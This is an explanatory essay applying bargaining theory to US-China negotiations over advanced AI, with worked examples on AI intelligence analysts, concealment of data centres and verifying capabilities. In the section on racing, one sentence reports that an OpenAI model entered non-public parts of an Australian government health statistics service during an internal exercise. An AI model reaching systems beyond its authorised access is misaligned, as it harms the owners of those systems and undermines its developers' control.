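# Can AI help rival states bargain over advanced AI?

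## Why do rational rivals fight or race when a deal would serve both?

The bargaining theory of conflict, a branch of international relations, treats war as a failed negotiation. Suppose two states want the same stretch of land, and each could try to take it by force. Fighting would destroy lives and wealth whoever won, so both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce. States often do settle this way, and the theory is meant to explain why they sometimes fail to.

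Scholars developed the theory to explain wars, but it also applies, imperfectly, to states racing to build advanced AI, meaning systems that could do most of the work of skilled people, perhaps better. The United States and China are the main example. President Donald Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Yet in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and to open a channel for AI incidents.

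AI is the subject of the bargaining, but it might also help the negotiators. An AI system might estimate what a rival can do, draft and exchange offers, or take confidential information from both sides and propose terms. Whether any of this would help depends on what is preventing a deal.

### Fearon's puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard statement of the problem in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He showed that "under very broad conditions" there is a peaceful bargain that both states would prefer to war. Many of his colleagues had held that rational states fight when no such bargain exists, so his result meant that their wars needed another explanation.

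Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize that each values at 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting whoever wins. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. These are their reservation values, the worst deals they would accept instead of no deal. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves B with between 0.3 and 0.5, so both do better than they would by fighting. These divisions make up the bargaining range. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, for example, each has 0.1 more than it could expect from war.

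The range is 0.2 wide, which is the sum of the two sides' costs. If p is A's chance of winning, the range runs from p minus A's cost to p plus B's cost. A change in relative strength moves the range but does not shrink it. If A's chance rises to 0.8, the acceptable deals lie between 0.7 and 0.9. So the balance of power, whether lopsided or even, does not explain a war. Nor does the fact that each side expected to gain by fighting. In the example, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both expect to gain from it, yet both would rather settle.

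This argument rests on three modest assumptions. There must be a true probability that A would win, even if the two governments disagree about it. Neither leader can enjoy gambling for its own sake, because one who would rather toss a coin for the whole prize than take half of it for certain might reject every division. And negotiators must be able to divide the prize in any proportion.

The example does not determine where in the range the deal falls. A would like 0.7 and B would like to give only 0.5, and they may haggle hard over the difference. Claims that AI will "improve negotiation" can mean that it helps one side get a larger share or that it helps both sides reach a deal they would otherwise have missed. An adviser who wins A an extra 0.1 takes it from B, while one who makes the deal possible leaves the two sides 0.2 better off in total.

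### Three ways to miss a deal

Fearon identified "essentially just two mechanisms" that could keep rational states from reaching a bargain they both prefer: private information and commitment problems. He allowed that indivisible stakes could also prevent one, but found that explanation less convincing in practice.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. A government knows the state of its forces and the losses it would accept better than any rival does. It cannot convince a rival just by telling the truth, because weak states gain by sounding strong, so the rival discounts whatever it hears. The rival must then make an offer without knowing how strong or resolved its opponent is, and sometimes it offers too little.

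In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it, and no court can force states to keep their word. The problem is worst when both sides expect a power shift, a change in relative strength that alters what each could win by force. A rising state can promise to stay moderate once it is strong, but its rival knows that nothing will then hold it to that promise. Even when both sides have all the facts, the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

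Stakes are indivisible when the parties cannot split them without losing most of their value, as when two claimants want one throne. Fearon doubted this explanation because states can usually trade something else, such as money or a concession in another dispute, to even out the result. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibilities "should really be seen as commitment problems".

All of this treats a state as a single rational actor. Fearon set aside two other kinds of explanation without denying them. Anger or wishful thinking can lead leaders to misjudge, and leaders who get the glory of a war while other people suffer the harm may fight even when their country would gain from a deal. AI policy also involves domestic politics. More than one department handles US policy on AI chip exports, for instance, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of differences with Commerce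 Secretary Howard Lutnick's views before playing them down, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A better estimate of China's strength would not necessarily end such a disagreement.

Working within Fearon's theory, Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that its conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Rivals have private information for decades and mostly do not fight over it. On his account, the outbreak of any one war is partly pure chance, and explaining it is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, a tool that reduced private information would make a breakdown less likely but could not rule one out in a given crisis, and one success or failure would be poor evidence of whether the tool worked.

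### From war to racing

Without a deal, rival states go on racing, which costs each of them money and reduces safety because developers in a hurry have less time to test what they build. The two sides also share the risk of an accident, since a system that slips out of its developer's control could do damage in another country. This has already happened on a small scale. The American developer OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

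When racing carries a shared risk that a deal would remove, the range of deals that suit both sides is wider. In an invented example, the prize is still worth 1 and A has a 0.6 chance of coming first. Racing costs each side 0.05 more than a slower, agreed pace would, and carries a 0.2 chance of an accident that destroys the prize for both. A then expects 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.43 from racing, and B expects 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.27. A deal that removed the accident risk would suit both if it gave A between 0.43 and 0.73 and B the rest. The width of that range, 0.3, is the accident risk plus the two sides' costs. If the deal removed only some of the risk, the range would be narrower.

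The result depends heavily on what the governments believe about racing:

| What both sides believe about racing | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 chance of an accident that destroys the prize; racing costs each side 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| The same, but an accident also costs each side a further 1 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.23 to 0.93 |
| 0.05 chance of an accident that destroys the prize; racing earns each side 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.57 | none |

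The biggest difference between an AI race and a war is that the race may have no bargaining range, meaning no deal that both sides prefer. War destroys things, so both sides lose something by fighting. Racing to build AI also produces things that people will pay for, and a government may think that full speed is profitable and accidents are unlikely. If both governments think so, they will prefer racing to any deal the other would accept, and there is no bargaining failure to explain. Evidence about accident risk could then matter more than negotiating skill, because it might create a bargaining range.

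Even when a range of deals would serve both sides, neither can get the benefit by slowing down alone. Suppose that each state's racing contributes half of the 0.2 accident risk, and that if A slows down while B does not, A's chance of coming first falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A would save the 0.05 it loses by racing and halve the accident risk, but its expected payoff would be 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, less than the 0.43 it expects from racing. B is in the same position, so both can sincerely worry about the danger and still keep racing.

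The analogy with war is loose in other ways too. A war begins only when someone decides to start it, but the AI race is already under way, so a deal would have to stop or slow work that companies and ministries do every day. Companies also do most of the building, so a government that signs an agreement must then make its own firms keep it. It is also unclear what winning means. A lead might amount to a few good years for one country's industry, or it might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no coalition of rivals could resist the state that holds it. Neither government knows which, or how fast AI will advance. The examples leave out this shared uncertainty, meaning ignorance common to both sides, because they use a single known figure of 0.6.

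### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had let more than two years pass since the Geneva meeting.

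Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This is presumably why both governments referred to the "next" exchange when they published the results of Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's dangers and advantages, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprinted this passage beside its Chinese counterpart. In the Chinese text, carried by Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments also announced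 a bilateral communication channel, for "SI incidents" in the American version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." Berkowitz reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The discrepancy is minor, but the two governments could not settle on a name for the subject of a three-sentence agreement.

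Neither text limits what either country may build, train or sell. In the terms of the race example, the governments have begun to talk about the accident risk but not about how to divide the prize. Even on accidents, EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

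Chinese commentary has shown some interest in filling the gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported after the summit that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI talks discuss?") listed shared risk levels, rules on what to report and how quickly, and the inclusion of more countries in the discussion. It also called for consequences for a side that failed to report. Before the November summit, Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods and of a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes added that he expected to raise checks on advanced systems before their release, a subject missing from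 China's public summary.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He also said this had "nothing to do with competition". That competition was evident three days before the meeting, when the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

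It remains unconfirmed whether officials held the dialogue session due in November. The Straits Times had described it in advance as a Shenzhen dialogue, but EconoTimes noted on 17 November that the governments had not announced a separate date. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's account of the summit covers the understanding on military decisions but does not mention a dialogue session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

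### Three jobs for an AI system

Negotiators in such talks could use AI in three roles, which differ mainly in how much the rival has to trust the system.

An AI analyst estimates facts for one side, such as a rival's capabilities. It might use published research, chip shipments, satellite images of data centres and electricity records to estimate how large a model the rival could train this year, with a margin of error. Human analysts in intelligence services already do this work. The rival does not have to consent to the work or even know about it, so it has no reason to believe the result. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". An AI analyst would try to make that estimate more precise, but Beijing would not accept it on Washington's word.

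An AI delegate negotiates for one government, which tells it what matters most, what it may trade away and the least the government will accept. The delegate then makes and answers offers. It could search thousands of possible packages for ones both sides might sign, such as a package in which one side concedes on inspections and gains on chip sales. The government could let the delegate make binding commitments but, between great powers, would far more plausibly leave the final decision to its officials. The rival must be willing to negotiate with the delegate but need not confide in it. Because the delegate serves its own government, it may focus on winning better terms when reaching any deal at all is more urgent.

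A confidential intermediary is a neutral system that hears both sides' secrets and reveals only a proposed deal. In the example of the disputed prize, A would tell the system that it would accept as little as 0.5, and B would say that it would concede as much as 0.7. The system could then propose 0.6 without revealing either figure. Human mediators do something similar, but they remember what each party said and may one day repeat it. A machine could in principle erase everything except the proposal. Both governments would have to believe that it does so, and that nobody on the other side wrote its instructions. Each would also have to decide whether to tell it the truth, since A might get more than 0.6 by claiming to need 0.65.

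## Can AI analysts uncover what a rival's AI can do?

An AI analyst could uncover information that a rival keeps private, which would often help negotiators. But more knowledge on one side does not always make a deal more likely, as a small example shows.

### A gamble on the rival's strength

Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize worth 1 and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. This time A makes a single demand, and if B rejects it, they fight. B knows its own strength, but A knows only that B is either weak, in which case A would win a war with probability 0.7, or strong, in which case A would win with probability 0.4.

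A weak B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so it will let A take up to 0.8. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will let A take no more than 0.5. A's two sensible demands are therefore 0.5, which B will accept whatever its strength, and 0.8, which only a weak B will accept. If A demands 0.8 from a strong B, it gets a war worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A.

Let q be the chance that B is weak. Asking for 0.8 gives A an expected 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.5q, which is more than 0.5 when q is above 0.4. A rational A then asks for 0.8, and the risk of war is 1 − q, the chance that B is strong. A strong B cannot prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak B would gain 0.3 by making the same announcement.

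Now suppose A has an analyst that is right 90% of the time, whether B is weak or strong. If q is 0.6, A would have gambled without the analyst, at a 40% risk of war. A report that B is strong lowers the chance that B is weak from 60% to 14%, so A asks for only 0.5. War now happens only if B is strong and the analyst calls it weak, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%.

If q is 0.3, the same analyst makes war more likely. Without the analyst, A would ask for 0.5. A report that B is weak raises the probability of weakness from 30% to 79%, so A asks for 0.8 instead. The risk of war then rises from zero to 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, which is the chance that B is strong but reported as weak. A gets 0.567 on average instead of 0.5, while B's expected share falls from 0.5 to 0.419. A would therefore want the analyst in both cases, despite the added risk of war in this one.

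The size of the danger depends on how good the analyst is:

| How often the analyst is right | Risk of war if B is weak with probability 0.6 | Risk of war if B is weak with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No analyst | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 12% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% | 7% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

An analyst that is right 60% of the time has no effect, because its reports are too unreliable to change A's demand. At 70%, the reports are reliable enough to embolden a cautious A but still wrong often enough to be dangerous. Above 70%, the risk shrinks as the analyst becomes more accurate.

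In this example, the only mistake that leads to war is calling a strong B weak. If the analyst calls a weak B strong, A settles for 0.5 when it could have had 0.8, but avoids war. A government choosing an AI analyst would therefore need to know how often it makes each mistake, not just its overall accuracy.

Political scientists have found similar effects in more general models. In Arena and Wolford's 2012 model, a country decides how heavily to arm and how much intelligence to gather, then receives an imperfect signal of its opponent's strength. They showed that a rational country may choose a level of intelligence gathering at which the signal can make war more likely than if it had gathered none. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) showed that learning from noisy evidence is enough to produce this result, even without a choice between arms and intelligence.

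In Fey's model, A's chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, and A receives one piece of good or bad news about it. With costs of 0.1 a side, his formulas give an 80% risk of war before the news. Bad news leads A to cut its demand from 0.9 to 0.7, but the risk still rises to 84%, because B is now likely to be strong and the cut is too small. Good news lowers the risk to 67%. Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average risk falls to about 76%. In the example with the cautious A, the average risk rises. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, reported a similar result from work with Thomas Jensen. They gave B three possible levels of resolve and found that a better signal sometimes made war more likely on average.

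All these models allow a single demand, after which the parties settle or fight. That probably overstates the danger in an AI race, where a government that asks for too much can make a better offer a month later and lose only that month. The evidence from actual wars is also mixed. Fey cites one study that found little sign that information from battles ends wars, and another that found preliminary support for the idea that less uncertainty means less conflict.

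### Counting cooling towers in Inner Mongolia

In a race, B's strength is its chance of building the most capable AI first. That chance depends on chips, algorithms, data and people. Chips are the easiest of these to observe from outside because they need large buildings and a lot of electricity, and they give off heat that the buildings must remove.

The research group Epoch AI used this to estimate the capacity of a campus that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). The group bought high-resolution satellite images and looked for cooling equipment on and around the buildings. One of the campus's three zones had few cooling towers, so its buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, four finished buildings had dense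 cooling. Epoch AI used the type, size and number of the cooling units to work out how much heat they could remove, and from that estimated that the computers inside could draw 286 megawatts of electricity.

The images also gave clues about which buildings were running. Coloured smears on some of the fans meant the blades were turning, and one cooling tower seemed to have water vapour above it. By August 2026 three of the four buildings were in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts their power at 170 megawatts, a figure reduced because about a quarter of the server racks in the district are reportedly empty.

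To estimate the number of chips from the electricity, the group assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them, and used its own estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which models Horinger held. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI converts chip totals into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance, and counts a 910C as 0.76 of an H100. Horinger's chips came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

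The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, but the estimate is still useful for comparing sites. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity by Epoch AI's central figures. Even at the top of its range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The method can therefore show that Colossus 2 is much larger, but not exactly how much larger.

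However, it covers only one site. Epoch AI estimates that by August Horinger had taken 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The width of that range is 37 times Horinger's computing power.

Tests of the method have gone fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its cooling model was almost exactly right at the two sites where the group learned the true cooling capacity. Where the group had some other figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, since the group had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Most of the sites in its database are American,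 and outside the United States there may be no permits online to check an estimate against.

Images can also help check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A picture from 3 April showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at Elon Musk's first Colossus site, which had permits for 15.

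Outsiders can examine the chips as well as the buildings. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that the US government and others had obtained Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and that every one contained silicon made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that sanctions bar from supplying Huawei. Analysts can also use supply estimates to bound what a rival could be hiding. High-bandwidth memory, a component of every advanced AI chip, is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its chip output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

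### What a building does not reveal

A government wants to know more than how much computing power its rival has. Even when Epoch AI has a good estimate of a data centre's computing power, it sometimes cannot tell which company uses the centre or how much of it that company rents. Cooling towers also look the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Developers reveal more when they publish their work. The Chinese delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained a large model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. It didn't name the type, but said each chip had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, used this to rule out Huawei's 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and settle on the 910B or something like it. He then estimated the computation used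 in training by multiplying the size of the model's active part by the amount of text it learned from and a standard factor of six.

Such inferences are weaker when a developer publishes less. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) but uses only 104 billion of them on each fragment of text. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on, so Cunningham borrowed LongCat's figure and estimated that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is about a quarter of the threshold at which a 2023 US order required developers to report a training run, yet Western commentators have described K3 as a frontier-class model. An analyst who judged Moonshot by its chips alone would have underrated it, because better algorithms had reduced the number of chips it needed.

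Analysts can test a released model to establish a minimum for what its developer can do, but the tests reveal little about a better model the developer is keeping back. Intentions are even harder to uncover. No picture of Horinger could show whether Beijing would use a lead in AI to sell software or to threaten Taiwan, or whether it would slow down if Washington did.

On questions like these, one indiscreet person may reveal more than a satellite. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, spent almost four hours talking privately to investors, and in July a transcript spread online. 李 and 温 (2026) reported in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in his closed meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes?") that institutional investors in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript.

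Liang said the company had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of quotations from the meeting. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang estimated the lag for China's AI industry at six to 18 months and attributed it mainly to a shortage of computing power. Cunningham added that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips. Satellites could not have supplied any of this information. But it is one man's account, and a founder who is raising money may have reason to emphasize a shortage that money could ease.

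### Where AI would help an analyst

Much of the work behind these estimates is slow and repetitive, and AI could do more of it. Epoch AI's researchers now use AI tools mainly for text. When they cannot find a data centre in published images, the tools search local governments' permit databases and look for other documents that might give its address. People still do some of the searching by hand. The group does not report how often the tools find or miss the right document.

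The errors measured at Horinger and elsewhere came from a statistical model of cooling equipment and from the people who identified the units, so an AI analyst would have to be tested separately. It might count fans in thousands of images a day, while a small team can study a few dozen sites. The wider coverage would matter because Epoch AI estimates that its database includes only 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. But an AI could still misinterpret the images. When Epoch AI analysed a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. A person noticed that this was far too high for a building of that size. An automated system would need a similar check, or it might repeat the mistake at every site with the same equipment.

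AI should help at least as much with translation and open-source collection. Part of the evidence on Horinger was a Chinese local government's notice that one building had passed a completion filing. Meituan's remark about memory was a single detail in a long technical account. A system that reads every such document in the original language could find many more clues and compare them. Epoch AI made this kind of comparison for one OpenAI site in Texas, where it had six separate estimates of the power supply to each building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

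Forecasts are easier to score than most intelligence judgements. Epoch AI expects Horinger's fourth AI building to start up around 22 December 2026 and a fifth in February 2028, and analysts can check both dates against later images. An AI analyst could build a track record by making thousands of dated predictions like these. But a good record on construction dates would be weak evidence that it can judge a secret algorithm or a leader's intentions, and the truth about those may not emerge for decades. High scores on general tests of translation or forecasting are also weak evidence, because nobody in those tests is trying to deceive the system.

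AI analysts should be compared with human ones, who also make mistakes. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examined about 2,000 national security officials and found them overconfident. If AI analysts are overconfident too, or if officials trust them too much, acting on their reports becomes a worse gamble. Suppose the cautious A described earlier faces a B that is weak with probability 0.3. A's analyst is right only 60% of the time, but A believes the figure is 90%. A therefore acts on reports it should ignore, which raises the risk of war from zero to 28% and slightly lowers A's own expected share, from 0.5 to 0.498. If A had been told the analyst's true error rate, it would have ignored the reports and the risk of war would have stayed at zero.

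### Concealment and planted evidence

A rival that knows how analysts work can try to defeat them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but that searching for smaller ones becomes intractable. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, a site at that threshold would draw about 21 megawatts. More efficient chips would need less electricity, so the same computing power would fit into a smaller building. The paper cites Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so a rival would have many places to hide such a site.

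A data centre's design can also help conceal it. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter, but a government with something to hide might accept the extra cost. It might also build underground, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that intelligence agencies already have ways of detecting underground construction. The same paper is pessimistic about telling AI data centres from other kinds by satellite, whereas Epoch AI relies on the density of the cooling equipment to do so. Epoch AI's approach seems to work on sites whose owners have not tried to disguise them, which are easier to identify than a secret programme's sites would be.

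Front companies can disguise purchases. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another firm, Sophgo. Investigators discovered this by taking apart finished chips, after Huawei already had them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also checking the records of companies that supply other specialised data centre equipment, which could expose a hidden site. To keep a site hidden, a rival would then have to deceive several industries at once.

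Planting false evidence is often easier than hiding the truth. The Horinger estimate includes a reported server rack occupancy rate of about 76%, which can't be checked from satellite images. If every rack were full, the campus would have about a third more computing power than Epoch AI's central figure. Nobody has suggested that the rate is false, but it shows how one number in a public document can affect an estimate that otherwise comes from photographs. An AI analyst that reads millions of documents will come across more planted ones than a human would. If the analyst runs on a model that anyone can buy, the rival can test its forgeries on a copy first.

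Deception can cause harm even when it convinces nobody. In the earlier case, B was weak with probability 0.6, and a good analyst cut the risk of war from 40% to 4%. Suppose a weak B learns to pass for strong half the time, perhaps by leaking inflated test results, while the analyst still recognises a truly strong B 90% of the time. If A knows this, then even after a report that B is strong, A sees a 45% chance that B is weak. A gambles when that chance is above 40%, so it demands 0.8 whatever the analyst reports, and the risk of war returns to 40%.

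A rival may also want to look weaker than it is. In the example, a strong B gains nothing by this, since it gets 0.5 either way. In an AI race, a strong rival might gain, because seeming to catch up makes tighter export controls or a faster effort by the leader more likely. American analysts in the late 1950s overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and an AI analyst could overestimate or underestimate a rival.

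*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* predicts that states will respond to better prediction with new forms of secrecy, as they did when satellites made the physical world easier to see. It says private information between great powers probably would not shrink much. This seems right for algorithms and plans, which take up no space and can stay within a small group. It is less convincing for computing power, because the world's largest data centres will be hard to hide, and splitting them into hundreds of small sites would make it harder to train one large model.

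Officials can also learn about a rival's AI by talking to the other side. In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, argued that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that without it the United States would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read such statements too, and will have little reason to be frank unless they can prove a particular fact about their AI without revealing the rest.

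## Can a state prove what its AI can do without handing it over?

A rival will discount a government's boasts about its AI, and published test scores are not much more convincing. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not tell whether the model a company had tested was the one customers were using. Claims about training are also hard for outsiders to check. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that rules based on how much computation a developer used rely on the developer's own reports.

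To convince a rival, a state has to show something that a weaker state could not, but the rival may learn from what it sees.

### When silence looks like weakness

One argument holds that a state with strong AI will end up proving it, because silence would look like weakness. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose B's strength is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5, each equally likely, and bargaining gives B a share of the prize equal to A's best estimate of its strength. If B always keeps quiet, A's estimate is the average, 0.33. If B's strength is 0.5, it would rather prove it and get 0.5. But once A expects this, A takes silence to mean that B's strength is 0.2 or 0.3, and its estimate falls to 0.25. B then does better by proving its strength if it is 0.3, too. B stays silent only if its strength is 0.2, which A correctly infers.

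This reasoning assumes that proof is free. It works less well if A learns something from the proof that helps it catch up or defend itself, which costs B part of its advantage:

| Cost to B of proving its strength | Strengths at which B proves it | A's estimate if B is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 only | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | none | 0.33 |

If proving its strength reduces B's payoff by 0.3, the strongest B gets 0.2 by proving it and 0.33 by staying silent. It therefore stays silent, just as a government with nothing to hide would. Silence is also hard to interpret when A doubts that B has any way to prove its strength, and Washington and Beijing do not yet have a test of AI that both trust.

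The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied the same choice for secret weapons and intelligence methods in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). Revealing a capability can deter a rival, but it also lets the rival prepare a countermeasure. They argue that a state is more willing to reveal a capability if it has others that could do the same job and if the rival would struggle to counter it.

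How much a state loses by revealing an AI capability depends on whether a rival can counter it. A rival can do little to counter a model that is good at writing software in general, and companies advertise such models to sell them. But if a model has found a way into the rival's military network, one software update could remove that advantage. States will therefore probably be more open about general ability than about the particular uses that would matter most in a conflict.

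### Solving a task the rival sets

The simplest test needs no special equipment. The rival writes problems that nobody has published, hands them over at an agreed time and waits for the answers.

A correct answer proves that the state could produce it in the time allowed, but not how. Human experts might have helped, or the state might have put the question to a commercial model from the rival's own country. If the state can recognise a right answer, it might also have run a weak model many times and submitted the attempt that worked. A model that solves a problem in only 2% of attempts has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. Setting a thousand problems with an hour to solve them would rule out most human help, but the state could still use more computers to run the extra attempts.

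The rival could use the model's answers to train a model of its own. A few dozen would be of little use, but a thousand long ones might help. The questions can also reveal a weakness, since a government that asks for help with a difficult step in chip manufacturing suggests that it cannot do the step itself. It may also get the solution without giving anything in return. Both sides might therefore prefer neutral puzzles, although these are weaker evidence of the abilities they worry about.

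A model can also score well on a test because its training data included the questions. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident record of a training run that would let an outsider check whether the developer trained the model on a given test question. However, the outsider needs access to at least the finished model, which a state would want to keep from its rival.

### Publishing a result that is easy to check

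Some problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. An RSA number is the product of two large prime numbers, and a common form of encryption relies on those primes being hard to find. Anyone who receives two primes can multiply them and see whether the result is the RSA number.

In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit (829-bit) number that RSA Laboratories had published as a challenge. The computation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years.

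If a state published such factors as proof of its AI's ability, a rival could confirm them but could not tell how the state had found them. The AI might have made a mathematical breakthrough, people might have done the work, or the state might simply have used a great many computers. The rival would also need to know who chose the number, since anyone can multiply two primes and pretend to have factored the result.

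Publishing proof of an advantage can also destroy that advantage. Some older systems still use 1024-bit keys, which cryptographers consider weak against well-funded attackers. An intelligence agency that could factor them might be reading a rival's messages, and announcing its success would prompt the rival to change its keys.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial answer. They convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A state could use one to prove that it knows the factors while keeping them secret. But that would not help the intelligence agency, because the claim alone would alert the rival. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes a more general form of this problem. In the extreme case, a public claim about a secret system is so specific that a reader could reconstruct the system from it, however good the proof.

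### Testing the model in a secure enclave

A state could also let its rival test the model without seeing it. The two states would use a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. They first agree on a testing program. Then the state loads its model and the rival loads its questions, both encrypted. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement, called an attestation, that this is the code it is running. The program marks the answers, releases the score and erases everything else. Negotiators might use similar hardware to exchange confidential offers.

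*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, 2025) describes a working prototype for auditing a model when its owner and the auditor do not trust each other. The prototype ran typical audit tests on Llama-3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download. This shows that the procedure works, but not that it would protect a secret that a foreign intelligence service badly wanted.

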